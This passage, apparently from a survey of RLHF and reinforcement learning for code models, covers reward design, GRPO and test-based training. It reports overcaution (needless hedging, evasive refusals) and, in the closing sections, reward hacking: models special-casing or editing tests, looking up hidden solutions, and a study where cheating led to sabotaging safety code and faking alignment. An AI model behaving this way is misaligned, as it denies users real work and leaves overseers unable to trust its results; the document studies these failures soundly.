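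In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found in summarisation experiments that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to prompts unlike the training data, but produced much less varied answers to the same prompt. The lack of variety is a problem for someone asking for ten story ideas, though it may not matter to a user who wants one good summary.

Losing variety also makes further training harder, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes writes. Wolf and colleagues say this is why policies stopped improving when they were trained continuously, without a return to the SFT model. These policies' average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the SFT model restored the variety but discarded the previous round's policy training.

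### Hedging and misplaced confidence

Models learn to hedge needlessly from the labels. InstructGPT's labellers rewarded humility, and the model learned to hedge even on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. Similarly, crowdworkers often rewarded Anthropic's early assistants for evasive replies to harmful requests, so the models learned to avoid the subject.

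In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used a language model instead of people to compare answers for harmlessness, guided by written principles. People still compared answers for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and the models tended to explain their objections instead of giving evasive answers. But with too much training, they became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most replies to harmful prompts. Written principles can correct a bias in human labels, but the policy can still over-optimise the reward model trained on the language model's choices.

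Calibration can suffer even when the labels are perfect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this, because the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Reinforcement learning instead maximises expected reward. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that chooses them in those proportions earns 0.58 on average, while one that always chooses A earns 0.70. Without a KL penalty, training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be right than before.

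In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. The comparison covers all of the post-training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole increase.

A confident style is a separate problem, because a model can sound certain even when it gives an answer a low probability. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO against an imperfect reward. On 320 held-out examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers grew by 86 words on average and used more citations and legal jargon. A score for how confident and lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

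The decline began early. On a smaller test set, accuracy was 50% after 15 training steps and 33% after 45, while the KL divergence had reached only about 0.007. A limit on KL divergence would have helped little, because the policy began to get worse when it had barely moved from its starting point.

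## Carrying the method over to code

A computer can check much of a program by running it, whereas checking a legal argument takes a lawyer. A small error can also do more damage in a program than in prose. An explanation of the moon landing is still useful if "astronaut" is misspelt, but a Python program won't run at all if it contains `if year % 4 = 0:` instead of `if year % 4 == 0:`.

Correct programs can also look very different from one another. One programmer might identify leap years with a chain of "if" statements, another with a single logical expression, and a third by calling a function from Python's standard library. So comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it.

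Few labellers can judge or write code well. Bai and colleagues thought that their crowdworkers most likely had little coding expertise, and never asked them to test the model's programming. Hiring programmers only partly solves this, because most people find it very hard to write code without bugs.

### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test runs one small part of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Here are three tests for a function that recognises leap years:

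```
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes the first two tests and fails the third, because 1900 wasn't a leap year. A function that also rejects every century year passes all three but is wrong about 2000, which was a leap year. Passing the tests shows only that a program handles the tested inputs.

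*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplied their training data, already contained solutions to many published ones. They ran the model's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because an untrusted program can damage the computer it runs on. They also scored the programs with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

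The usual measure on such benchmarks is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, developers sample n programs, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. If 3 of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. Of the 252 ways to choose five samples, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A simpler calculation treats 0.30 as the true chance of success and gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem and averaged the results over the problems.

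A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out the program that works. A programmer who wants a function completed often has no tests for it yet. With 100 samples per problem, the best model in the paper produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, that sample was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

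### Codex and Codex-S

The models in that paper were OpenAI's Codex family, whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Chen and colleagues took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and continued their next-token training on 159 gigabytes of public Python code from GitHub. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, while GPT-3 solved none. Starting from a model already trained on English text sped up training but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't improve the final result. They suggest this was because the code dataset was so large.

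Much of the code on GitHub, such as configuration files, scripts and data files, has little to do with writing a function from a description. The researchers therefore collected demonstrations closer to the task. About 10,000 came from programming contests and interview-practice sites, which supply a problem statement and a solution. About 40,000 more came from open-source projects. The researchers ran each project's own tests, recorded every function's inputs and outputs, and turned those records into unit tests.

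"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" filtered the training problems by having the 12-billion-parameter Codex attempt each one 100 times and discarding those with no passing attempt. This removed problems with descriptions too vague to work from, but also the hardest problems. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions to the remaining problems, excluding the prompt from the loss, produced Codex-S, which solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. Across model sizes, the average gain over Codex was 6.5 percentage points on pass@1 and 15.1 on pass@100. The larger gain on pass@100 suggests that fine-tuning did more than make the models consistent on problems they could already solve.

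Chen and colleagues also trained a model for the reverse task, describing what a given function does. Unit tests can't check descriptions, so the researchers graded 1,640 by hand, ten for each problem, and found 20.3% correct. Typical errors were omitting a detail, such as the need to round to two decimal places, or guessing the function's purpose from its name.

#### Buggy code in, buggy code out

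In another experiment, the researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, using ordinary bugs such as stopping a loop one step early. Before each test problem, they showed Codex three solved problems, with either correct or buggy solutions. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

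Imitation explains this well. On GitHub, a file with three careless functions is likely to contain a fourth, so a model trained to predict the next token lowers its loss by continuing in the same way. A larger model is better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why the gap grew. The main alternative explanation is that the buggy code was unfamiliar enough to disrupt the model. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of poor code. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones, so without them it wrote worse code than it was capable of.

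### What dialogue training did for code

Training on conversation also helped with code. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. The paper gives examples of this but no measured score.

Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python from GitHub and gave them Anthropic's usual helpfulness and harmlessness training, with almost no code in the comparisons or the prompts. This lowered the smaller models' scores on HumanEval and raised the larger models' scores. Reinforcement learning makes a model's samples less varied, which could have hurt pass@k at high values of k, so they tried ten sampling settings for the 52-billion-parameter model before and after the training and compared the best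 results. After the training, the model did better at every k from 1 to 100.

Dialogue training produced a modest gain. Prompting the original code model with sample conversations, including a couple of coding examples, worked slightly better. The training probably taught the model to treat the description as a request rather than teaching it anything new about programming. When the prompt contained buggy code, the trained models did no better than the ones they had started from.

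Test scores and human ratings can differ sharply for the same model. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a dialogue model that scored almost zero on HumanEval, although people were nearly as satisfied with its code as with code from the models it was compared with. The model added explanations to its code, so the output wouldn't run, but readers could skip them.

#### The code model behind GPT-3.5

According to OpenAI's "Model index for researchers", cited in *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), the GPT-3.5 series, which includes ChatGPT's first model, began with the code-completion model code-davinci-002. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on that model, and text-davinci-003 on text-davinci-002. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports that code-davinci-002 was trained on ordinary language and billions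 of lines of public source code. OpenAI then produced text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, tested these models and their GPT-3 predecessors on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of Python problems. The figures are pass@1, in per cent:

| Model | Main training | HumanEval, no worked examples | MBPP, three worked examples |
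|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 base model | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci, then SFT | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 base model, text and code | 24.2 | 67.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, then SFT | 29.3 | 70.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002, then PPO | 57.6 | 77.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | text-davinci-003, then optimised for chat | 53.9 | 82.3 |

GPT-3 could solve almost no HumanEval problems after the same kind of supervised training, so the ability came mostly from pretraining on code. The HumanEval score rose from 29.3 to 57.6 with reinforcement learning, but the MBPP score rose by only 6.8 points at the same step. MBPP's worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give, so much of the HumanEval gain may have come from answering in the right form. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed everything that changed between the two models, so the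 gain may not be due to reinforcement learning alone.

### Where code demonstrations come from now

HumanEval is now too easy to separate strong models. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports success rates above 95% for the best models. Developers increasingly train and test models on whole repositories, the folders of files that make up a software project.

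Developers still use expert-written solutions, such as those from programming contests, where tests are often available. But models now write far more solutions than people do. Developers sample several answers to a problem, run the tests and keep the answers that pass, as Olmo 3's developers did for many coding prompts. This removes most of the need for expert labellers, although a person or another model still has to write good tests.

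A commit is a saved change to a project, with a short message about its purpose. Commits can be used as examples of editing, with the message and the old code as the prompt and the new code as the answer. Programmers already make enormous numbers of commits, so nobody has to be paid to label them. But a message may be as vague as "fix bug", and a single commit may mix several unrelated changes.

The newest kind of demonstration is a recorded session in which an agent, a language model that can issue commands and read their results, works on a repository. Given a report that a program crashes on empty files, the agent might search for the relevant function, run the program to reproduce the crash, edit the code and run the tests. The whole session becomes one training example. As in a conversation with tools, the student model learns to predict the agent's actions, with the command results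 as context.

Stronger models usually produce these sessions. For *SWE-Next* (2026), researchers selected 3,700 sessions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini for fine-tuning. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a much larger collection of 100,000 test-checked tasks from 5,200 repositories. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on 25,000 of the tasks and produced 71,000 usable sessions, totaling about 3.5 billion tokens, or roughly 49,000 per session.

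#### How much the sessions help

The standard test is SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes it as 500 solvable tasks based on real GitHub issues (bug reports or change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model's resolve rate is the percentage of tasks it solves.

*MEnvAgent* (2026) fine-tuned several models on just 3,872 sessions, all of which had resolved their issue. Every model improved, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder matched OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Lego* (2026) built a set of 32,000 tasks and 18,000 sessions. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model fine-tuned on it resolved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, according to a comparison in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026). In the same comparison, the best 32-billion-parameter model with only supervised training resolved 62.4%. These scores depend on the training data and also on the scaffold,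 the software that gives a model its commands and shows it the results.

A session can succeed overall and still contain bad steps, such as a failed edit or a badly formed command. *SWE-Lego* leaves those steps out of the loss. The model still sees the failed edit and its error message, but trains only on the correct actions. This gives it examples of recovering from a mistake without training it to make the mistake. *SWE-Lego* also orders the sessions from easy to hard.

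Passing the tests is a fairly coarse filter. The tests pass whether an agent fixes a bug after reading two relevant files or after opening forty at random. *SWE-Prime* (2026) starts from a public set of 67,074 sessions by a large Qwen coding model, of which 32,161 resolved their issue. Its method then chooses among the successful sessions, because some are better training examples than others.

### What supervised fine-tuning on code leaves out

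The SFT loss doesn't measure whether a program works. Suppose a 100-token demonstration rejects users when `age < 18`, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. The average loss per token is about 0.105. If the model instead gives `<` a probability of 0.1 and most of the rest to `<=`, the loss rises to about 0.127, and a program sampled from the model will probably reject 18-year-olds. If the model gets the condition right but gives the variable name `total` a probability of 0.1 and most of the rest to `result`, the loss rises by the same amount, although the program would work just as well with `result` used throughout.

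Developers can use tests to choose which demonstrations to keep, but supervised fine-tuning itself doesn't use the test results. The model never runs its own programs during this training, so it gets no correction for bugs that its teacher didn't make. The mismatch between training and use also matters more in a 49,000-token session than in a short chat answer, because an early wrong edit changes what the agent sees afterwards.

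Filtering also throws away information about failure. In the collection that *SWE-Prime* uses, more than half the sessions (34,913) didn't resolve their issue. Some of them probably contain many sensible steps and one fatal error. Supervised fine-tuning can use the good steps if somebody identifies them, but not the error. Reinforcement learning can use both, with the test result as the reward.

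## Using test results as the reward for code

To use tests as the reward, developers need programming problems with tests, but not labellers or example solutions. The policy writes several programs for each problem. A sandbox runs each program on the tests, usually with a time limit, and the outcome becomes that program's reward. The training algorithm then updates the policy as it would with scores from a reward model, and the process repeats with the next batch of problems.

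*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran this loop 768 times in each experiment. Each round used 64 problems and 16 programs per problem, so one experiment required about 786,000 programs. Many of the problems had around 100 tests.

Unlike a reward model, a test doesn't become less reliable as the policy's answers change. But it covers only some inputs, so a policy can still earn a high reward with programs that are wrong on all the others.

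### Four outcomes in CodeRL

*CodeRL* (2022), an early system of this kind, gave a program a reward of −1.0 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed them all. The researchers trained a version of CodeT5 with 770 million parameters on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, half of them set aside for testing.

They subtracted a baseline from each reward. The baseline was the reward for the program the model wrote when it always chose the most likely token. If that program crashed, a sampled program that ran but gave a wrong answer scored −0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.3, and training made it more probable. The model could therefore learn from incorrect programs that failed less badly than the baseline.

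A smaller network, the critic, learned to predict the outcome from the program's text, and its predictions determined how much each token counted in the update. Tokens were weighted this way because a single stray space can break an otherwise correct Python program, and punishing every token equally would discourage the correct parts too. Pass@1 was 2.20% with the critic and 1.62% without it.

The supervised model had scored 2.00%, so training with the test-based reward added only 0.2 points. Continuing with supervised training alone lowered the score to 1.50%, probably because of overfitting. The best result, 2.69%, also relied on revising programs, whether they had passed or failed the examples in the problem statement.

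### Scoring each attempt against the others

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, needs no critic. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a passing program gets a reward of 1 and a failing one gets 0, and 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update then uses clipping, as PPO does.

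| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure therefore has a strong effect on the model. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

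Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, because rewards in those groups vary least. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division for this reason. In one of the paper's comparisons, putting the division back lowered pass@1 on problems from the contest site Codeforces from 40.4% to 38.1%.

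DeepSeek's researchers first used GRPO with a learned reward model and 64 answers to each question. The training raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%. The trained model's most common answer was right more often, but the model was no more likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

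#### Groups that teach nothing

Groups with identical rewards are very common on hard problems. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 66% of the time. Using 16 attempts reduces this to 44% but takes twice the compute. When Wang and colleagues trained with an all-or-nothing reward, 60% to 70% of groups typically provided no training signal.

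One response is to discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *NGRPO* (2025) describes an algorithm called DAPO that does this. However, the sandbox has still run all those programs, and the hardest problems still contribute nothing to the update.

### Partial credit

One possible reward is the share of tests a program passes, since a program that passes 9 of 10 looks closer to correct than one that passes none. Li and colleagues compared this reward with an all-or-nothing one, keeping the other settings the same. These are their average scores on two sets of test problems, in per cent. RLOO is like GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

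| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these runs, but the advantage disappeared. By the end of training, partial credit had made almost no difference to pass@1 in three runs and had lowered it in the fourth. It had also lowered pass@16 in all four. Using partial credit for the first third of training and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards didn't clearly help either.

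The pass-rate reward provided more varied feedback, with at least three different rewards in 77.5% of the groups that gave any signal, but it could steer training in the wrong direction. In one problem, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the *other* numbers, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided, which produced enormous integers, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another used a sound method but passed fewer tests because of a small error. The first program gets the higher pass-rate reward, although the second needs only a minor repair.

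To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed attempts on 392 problems into near misses and dead ends. Every attempt on these problems had failed at least one test. On 57% of the problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one, and the updates largely cancelled out. The sorting depends on DeepSeek-R1's judgement, but a separate calculation supports the finding. When no attempt had passed every test, an update based on pass rates barely changed the probability of a known correct solution.

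#### Weighting the tests

A related fault is that most tests are easy. Wang and colleagues found that for 53% of the problems in their training data, more than 90% of the tests had a pass rate above 80% before training began. A program can therefore get most of the reward without handling the difficult cases.

Their remedy divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. Program A passes only the nine easy tests, and program B passes five easy tests and the hard one. Under a plain pass rate, A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.6. If every test starts with a weight of 1, the remedy reduces each easy test's weight to 1/9 and leaves the hard test's at 1, so A earns 1 and B earns 5/9 + 1, or about 1.56. The full method also gives rarely passed tests some extra weight and adds a separate reward for passing every test.

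This reward raised pass@1 on the Codeforces problems from 31.6% to 40.4% when the model could try each problem up to four times and see the test results between tries. Using a plain pass rate alone lowered it to 29.4%. With only one try per problem, the average gain across benchmarks was 1.3 points. Li and colleagues, who found that weighting tests by difficulty didn't help, also allowed only one try, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Partial credit seems most useful when the model can build on a partly working program.

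#### Rewards for the early steps

Some graded rewards also give credit for producing a program that runs. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Passing tests adds up to 0.4 more, in proportion to the number passed. This is meant to help a model whose programs often crash or print nothing, but a program that ignores the question and prints "0" already gets 0.6 out of 1.

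A model can learn to collect partial reward without solving the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to write Lua and gave a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without errors but produced a wrong answer. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that printed a fixed value. It ended up worse at Lua problems than a version trained on Fortran.

If an honest attempt at a hard problem passes 10% of the time and crashes the rest, its average reward is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 that a draft printing "0" gets every time.

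### Rewards that don't run the program

Running code is slow, and on hard problems most attempts fail. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried four faster rewards. A format reward checks whether a script can extract any code from the answer, and a syntax reward checks whether the code parses. A static check looks for faults in the code without running it. A similarity reward compares the program with a reference solution.

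They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Two write from left to right, like the other models described so far. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with a block of blanks and fill it in over several passes. Averaging each model's pass@1 on five benchmarks gives these figures, in per cent:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
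|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Execution (running the tests) | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |
| Static checks | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Syntax | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Format | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |

Execution was the best reward for Qwen2.5-Coder, and static checks had the highest average for the other three models. Many of the differences are tiny. No reward moved Seed-Coder's average by more than about half a point, and Qwen2.5-Coder's largest gain from execution, from 88.4% to 91.5% on HumanEval, amounts to five problems out of 164. The clearest result was that rewarding DiffuCoder for valid syntax reduced its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%.

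Static checks also added little to the training time of the two left-to-right models, while running the tests roughly doubled it compared with the format and syntax rewards. But the researchers trained on the hardest part of their dataset, where running the tests gives the least feedback, and this probably favoured the alternatives. Static checks also can't detect that a leap-year function gives the wrong answer for 1900.

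Adding format and execution rewards together lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score to 47.6%. Introducing four rewards one at a time, each only after the model had mostly learned to satisfy the previous one, brought the score back to 64.6%, just below its starting level.

### Turning test results into preference pairs

Tests can also supply the labels for DPO, since a program that passes is better than one that fails. But most programming requests come without tests. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write a reference solution and a few tests for each request, and kept the tests only if the solution passed them. Between 42% and 64% were kept, depending on the source of the requests.

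The model in training then wrote 20 or more programs per request. The researchers removed programs that didn't run at all, then labeled the rest as preferred if they passed every test and rejected if they failed any. They dropped requests with no passing program. They then trained the model with DPO or with KTO, a related method that doesn't need pairs because it learns from single answers marked good or bad.

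KTO raised DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct's average score on four benchmarks from 71.8% to 76.2%. Fine-tuning the same model on only its passing programs lowered the score to 70.1%. KTO beat fine-tuning on passing programs for all six models in the main comparison, which is good evidence that training on the failed programs helped. Its gains over the starting models ranged from 1 point to almost 5.

#### When the tests are wrong

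Checking a test against a solution from the same model catches an error only if the two disagree. Suppose the model writes both as if every fourth year were a leap year. The solution classifies 1900 as a leap year, which matches the test, so both pass the filter. A correct program then fails the test and becomes a rejected answer, and training makes the model less likely to write it.

The problem is worse when a weaker model writes the tests. *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a dataset that StarCoder2-15B-Instruct had written for itself, including the tests. Only 48% of the answers passed tests written by a much larger model.

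Their method has the model write several programs and several tests for each problem, then runs every program on every test. For example, the model might write three programs to identify leap years: one that is correct, one that only checks divisibility by 4, and one that crashes. Its three tests might check that 2024 is a leap year, that 1900 is not, and, incorrectly, that 2023 is. No program passes all three tests, so requiring a program to pass every test would mean discarding the problem.

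For the preferred answer, DSTC instead pairs the program that passes the most tests, which here is the correct one, with the hardest test it passes, the one about 1900. For the rejected answer, it takes the easiest test that at least one program fails, the one about 2024, and pairs it with the worst program that fails it, the one that crashes. Neither answer includes the wrong test. Because each answer contains both a program and a test, its label reflects whether that program actually passed that test in the sandbox, even when the test itself is doubtful.

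The method relies on errors in the tests being different from errors in the programs. If the third test's expected output had been that 1900 is a leap year, the correct program and the divisibility program would have tied with two passed tests each.

In practice the pairs improved but remained poor. The share in which the preferred program was correct and the rejected one wasn't rose from 26.2% to 36.9%, again judged by the larger model's tests. That was enough to change the results of training:

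| StarCoder2-15B-Instruct | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| DPO on ordinary self-made pairs | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| DPO with DSTC | 74.4 | 76.4 |
| KTO on ordinary self-made labels | 62.8 | 74.9 |
| KTO with DSTC | 73.8 | 75.9 |

On HumanEval, training on the model's own unfiltered tests lowered scores substantially, especially with KTO. DSTC instead raised them by about 2 points. On MBPP, DSTC made little difference, and ordinary DPO did slightly better.

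### Training agents on whole repositories

Companies now apply the same loop to coding agents. A task starts with a copy of a real project from before somebody fixed a bug. The agent tries to fix the bug, and the project's tests determine the reward. Some of the tests should fail before the human fix and pass after it, which shows that they detect the bug. Others should pass both before and after, so they can reveal whether the agent broke something that worked.

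DeepSeek described this check in its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2. It collected bug reports and their fixes from GitHub and had an agent install each project's software. It kept a task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and made no passing test fail, which left more than 20,000 tasks. Running tasks like these takes a lot of computing infrastructure. In July 2025, Moonshot AI reported that the system behind Kimi K2 could run over 10,000 sandboxes at once, and Alibaba reported 20,000 parallel environments for Qwen3-Coder.

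GRPO gives every token in a session the same advantage, so an agent that reads irrelevant files before fixing the bug becomes more likely to do so again. Li and colleagues mention the alternative of rewarding an agent for how closely its edit resembles the human programmer's. This needs no sandbox, but it penalises a correct fix that differs from the programmer's.

When OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025, it said it had trained the underlying model, codex-1, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. It wanted the model to write code that closely matched human style and the kind of changes reviewers prefer, and to keep running tests until they passed. OpenAI didn't explain how it rewarded style. Tests don't measure style, so the company must have used some other signal, such as human preferences or a model trained on them.

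### Gaming the tests

A policy earns the same reward whether it solves a problem or only gets the tests to pass. It can recognise the tested inputs and return the expected outputs, which programmers call special-casing. It can edit or delete the tests if it has access to them. It can also end the program early in a way that the test software wrongly records as a pass. *CodeRL* raised concerns about special-casing in 2022, because MBPP problems include their tests in the prompt.

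GRPO can quickly reinforce the habit of special-casing tests. If a problem is too hard for the model, or its tests are wrong, all honest attempts fail. If one program in a group of eight then passes by special-casing the tests, its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. Training on such problems is therefore especially likely to teach a model to cheat.

The behaviour also appears after training, under the same conditions. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned a test's expected values directly or changed a test to match its code. It typically did this after several failed attempts at a general solution, or when the tests contradicted one another.

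#### How often it happens

Cheating is hard to count when a program could have passed its tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of existing problems so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions can't pass these tests, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of the impossible coding problems in Anthropic's evaluations, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Such instructions aren't a dependable safeguard, though. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the same kind of prompt, but Opus 4.6's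 rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

These rates would greatly overstate how often the models cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They are better for comparing models and for estimating what happens when a user unknowingly asks for something impossible.

*EvilGenie* (2025) gives agents problems they can solve, but also gives them access to the tests. It detects cheating with hidden tests, with a language model that reads the code, and by checking whether the agent edited the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly. The language model was very good at spotting clear cases. Hidden tests added little, which is somewhat surprising because they are the obvious defence against special-casing, but they can't distinguish cheating from an unintentional bug.

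Agents can also look up the answer instead of working it out. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes agents that realised a benchmark's bug came from a public project and must already have been fixed. One agent found a web page that exposed the hidden tests and the official solution. Copying a fix inflates the benchmark score, but no test of the final code would catch it, because the fix is correct.

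The study *why do models task game*, which concentrates on DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that models that cheat more in agentic tasks also more often make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The researchers call this weak evidence for a general tendency to bluff, and note that differences between developers could explain it instead.

### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

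In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* directly tested whether learning to cheat at code *causes* other bad behaviour, which a correlation across models can't show. The researchers trained a pretrained model further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Claude's own training, choosing ones where those cheats worked.

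The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had intended. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misconduct, which nobody had trained it to commit. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, its reasoning in half of the responses involved pretending to be better behaved than it was.

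After ordinary RLHF on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in many agentic ones. A developer who checked only its conversations would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

The remedy that worked best for the effort it required was adding a line to the training instructions that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. They think a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so reinforcing forbidden cheating also reinforces the rest of that character, and that permitting the cheating removes this association.

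The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model the cheats in advance and picked tasks that rewarded them. The same summary of the Mythos Preview system card lists several kinds of corner-cutting but no clear case of deceptive action unrelated to the task. Still, the experiment's tasks were real, and a developer can easily include a few flawed tests among many thousands. Inoculation limits the harm from those tests but leaves the model just as likely to exploit them, so developers also have to find and repair them.

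## Human preferences and human checking of code

A program can legitimately pass all its tests and still be bad software. Suppose a developer asks for a function to store users' passwords, and the tests check that it accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one. A function that saves the passwords in an unencrypted text file would pass, but anyone who obtained the file could read them. The tests also wouldn't detect that every variable has a one-letter name, that the program will be very slow with a million users, or that the developer wanted people to log in with an existing Google account.

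Tools can measure some of this, for example by counting the instructions a program executes or searching it for known insecure patterns. But nobody has a formula for readability, and only the user knows what they wanted. Tests also require code that runs on its own, and Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that most real code depends on other code. Human judgement is therefore still useful for training code models, as long as people can judge code well enough.

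### Voting after running the program

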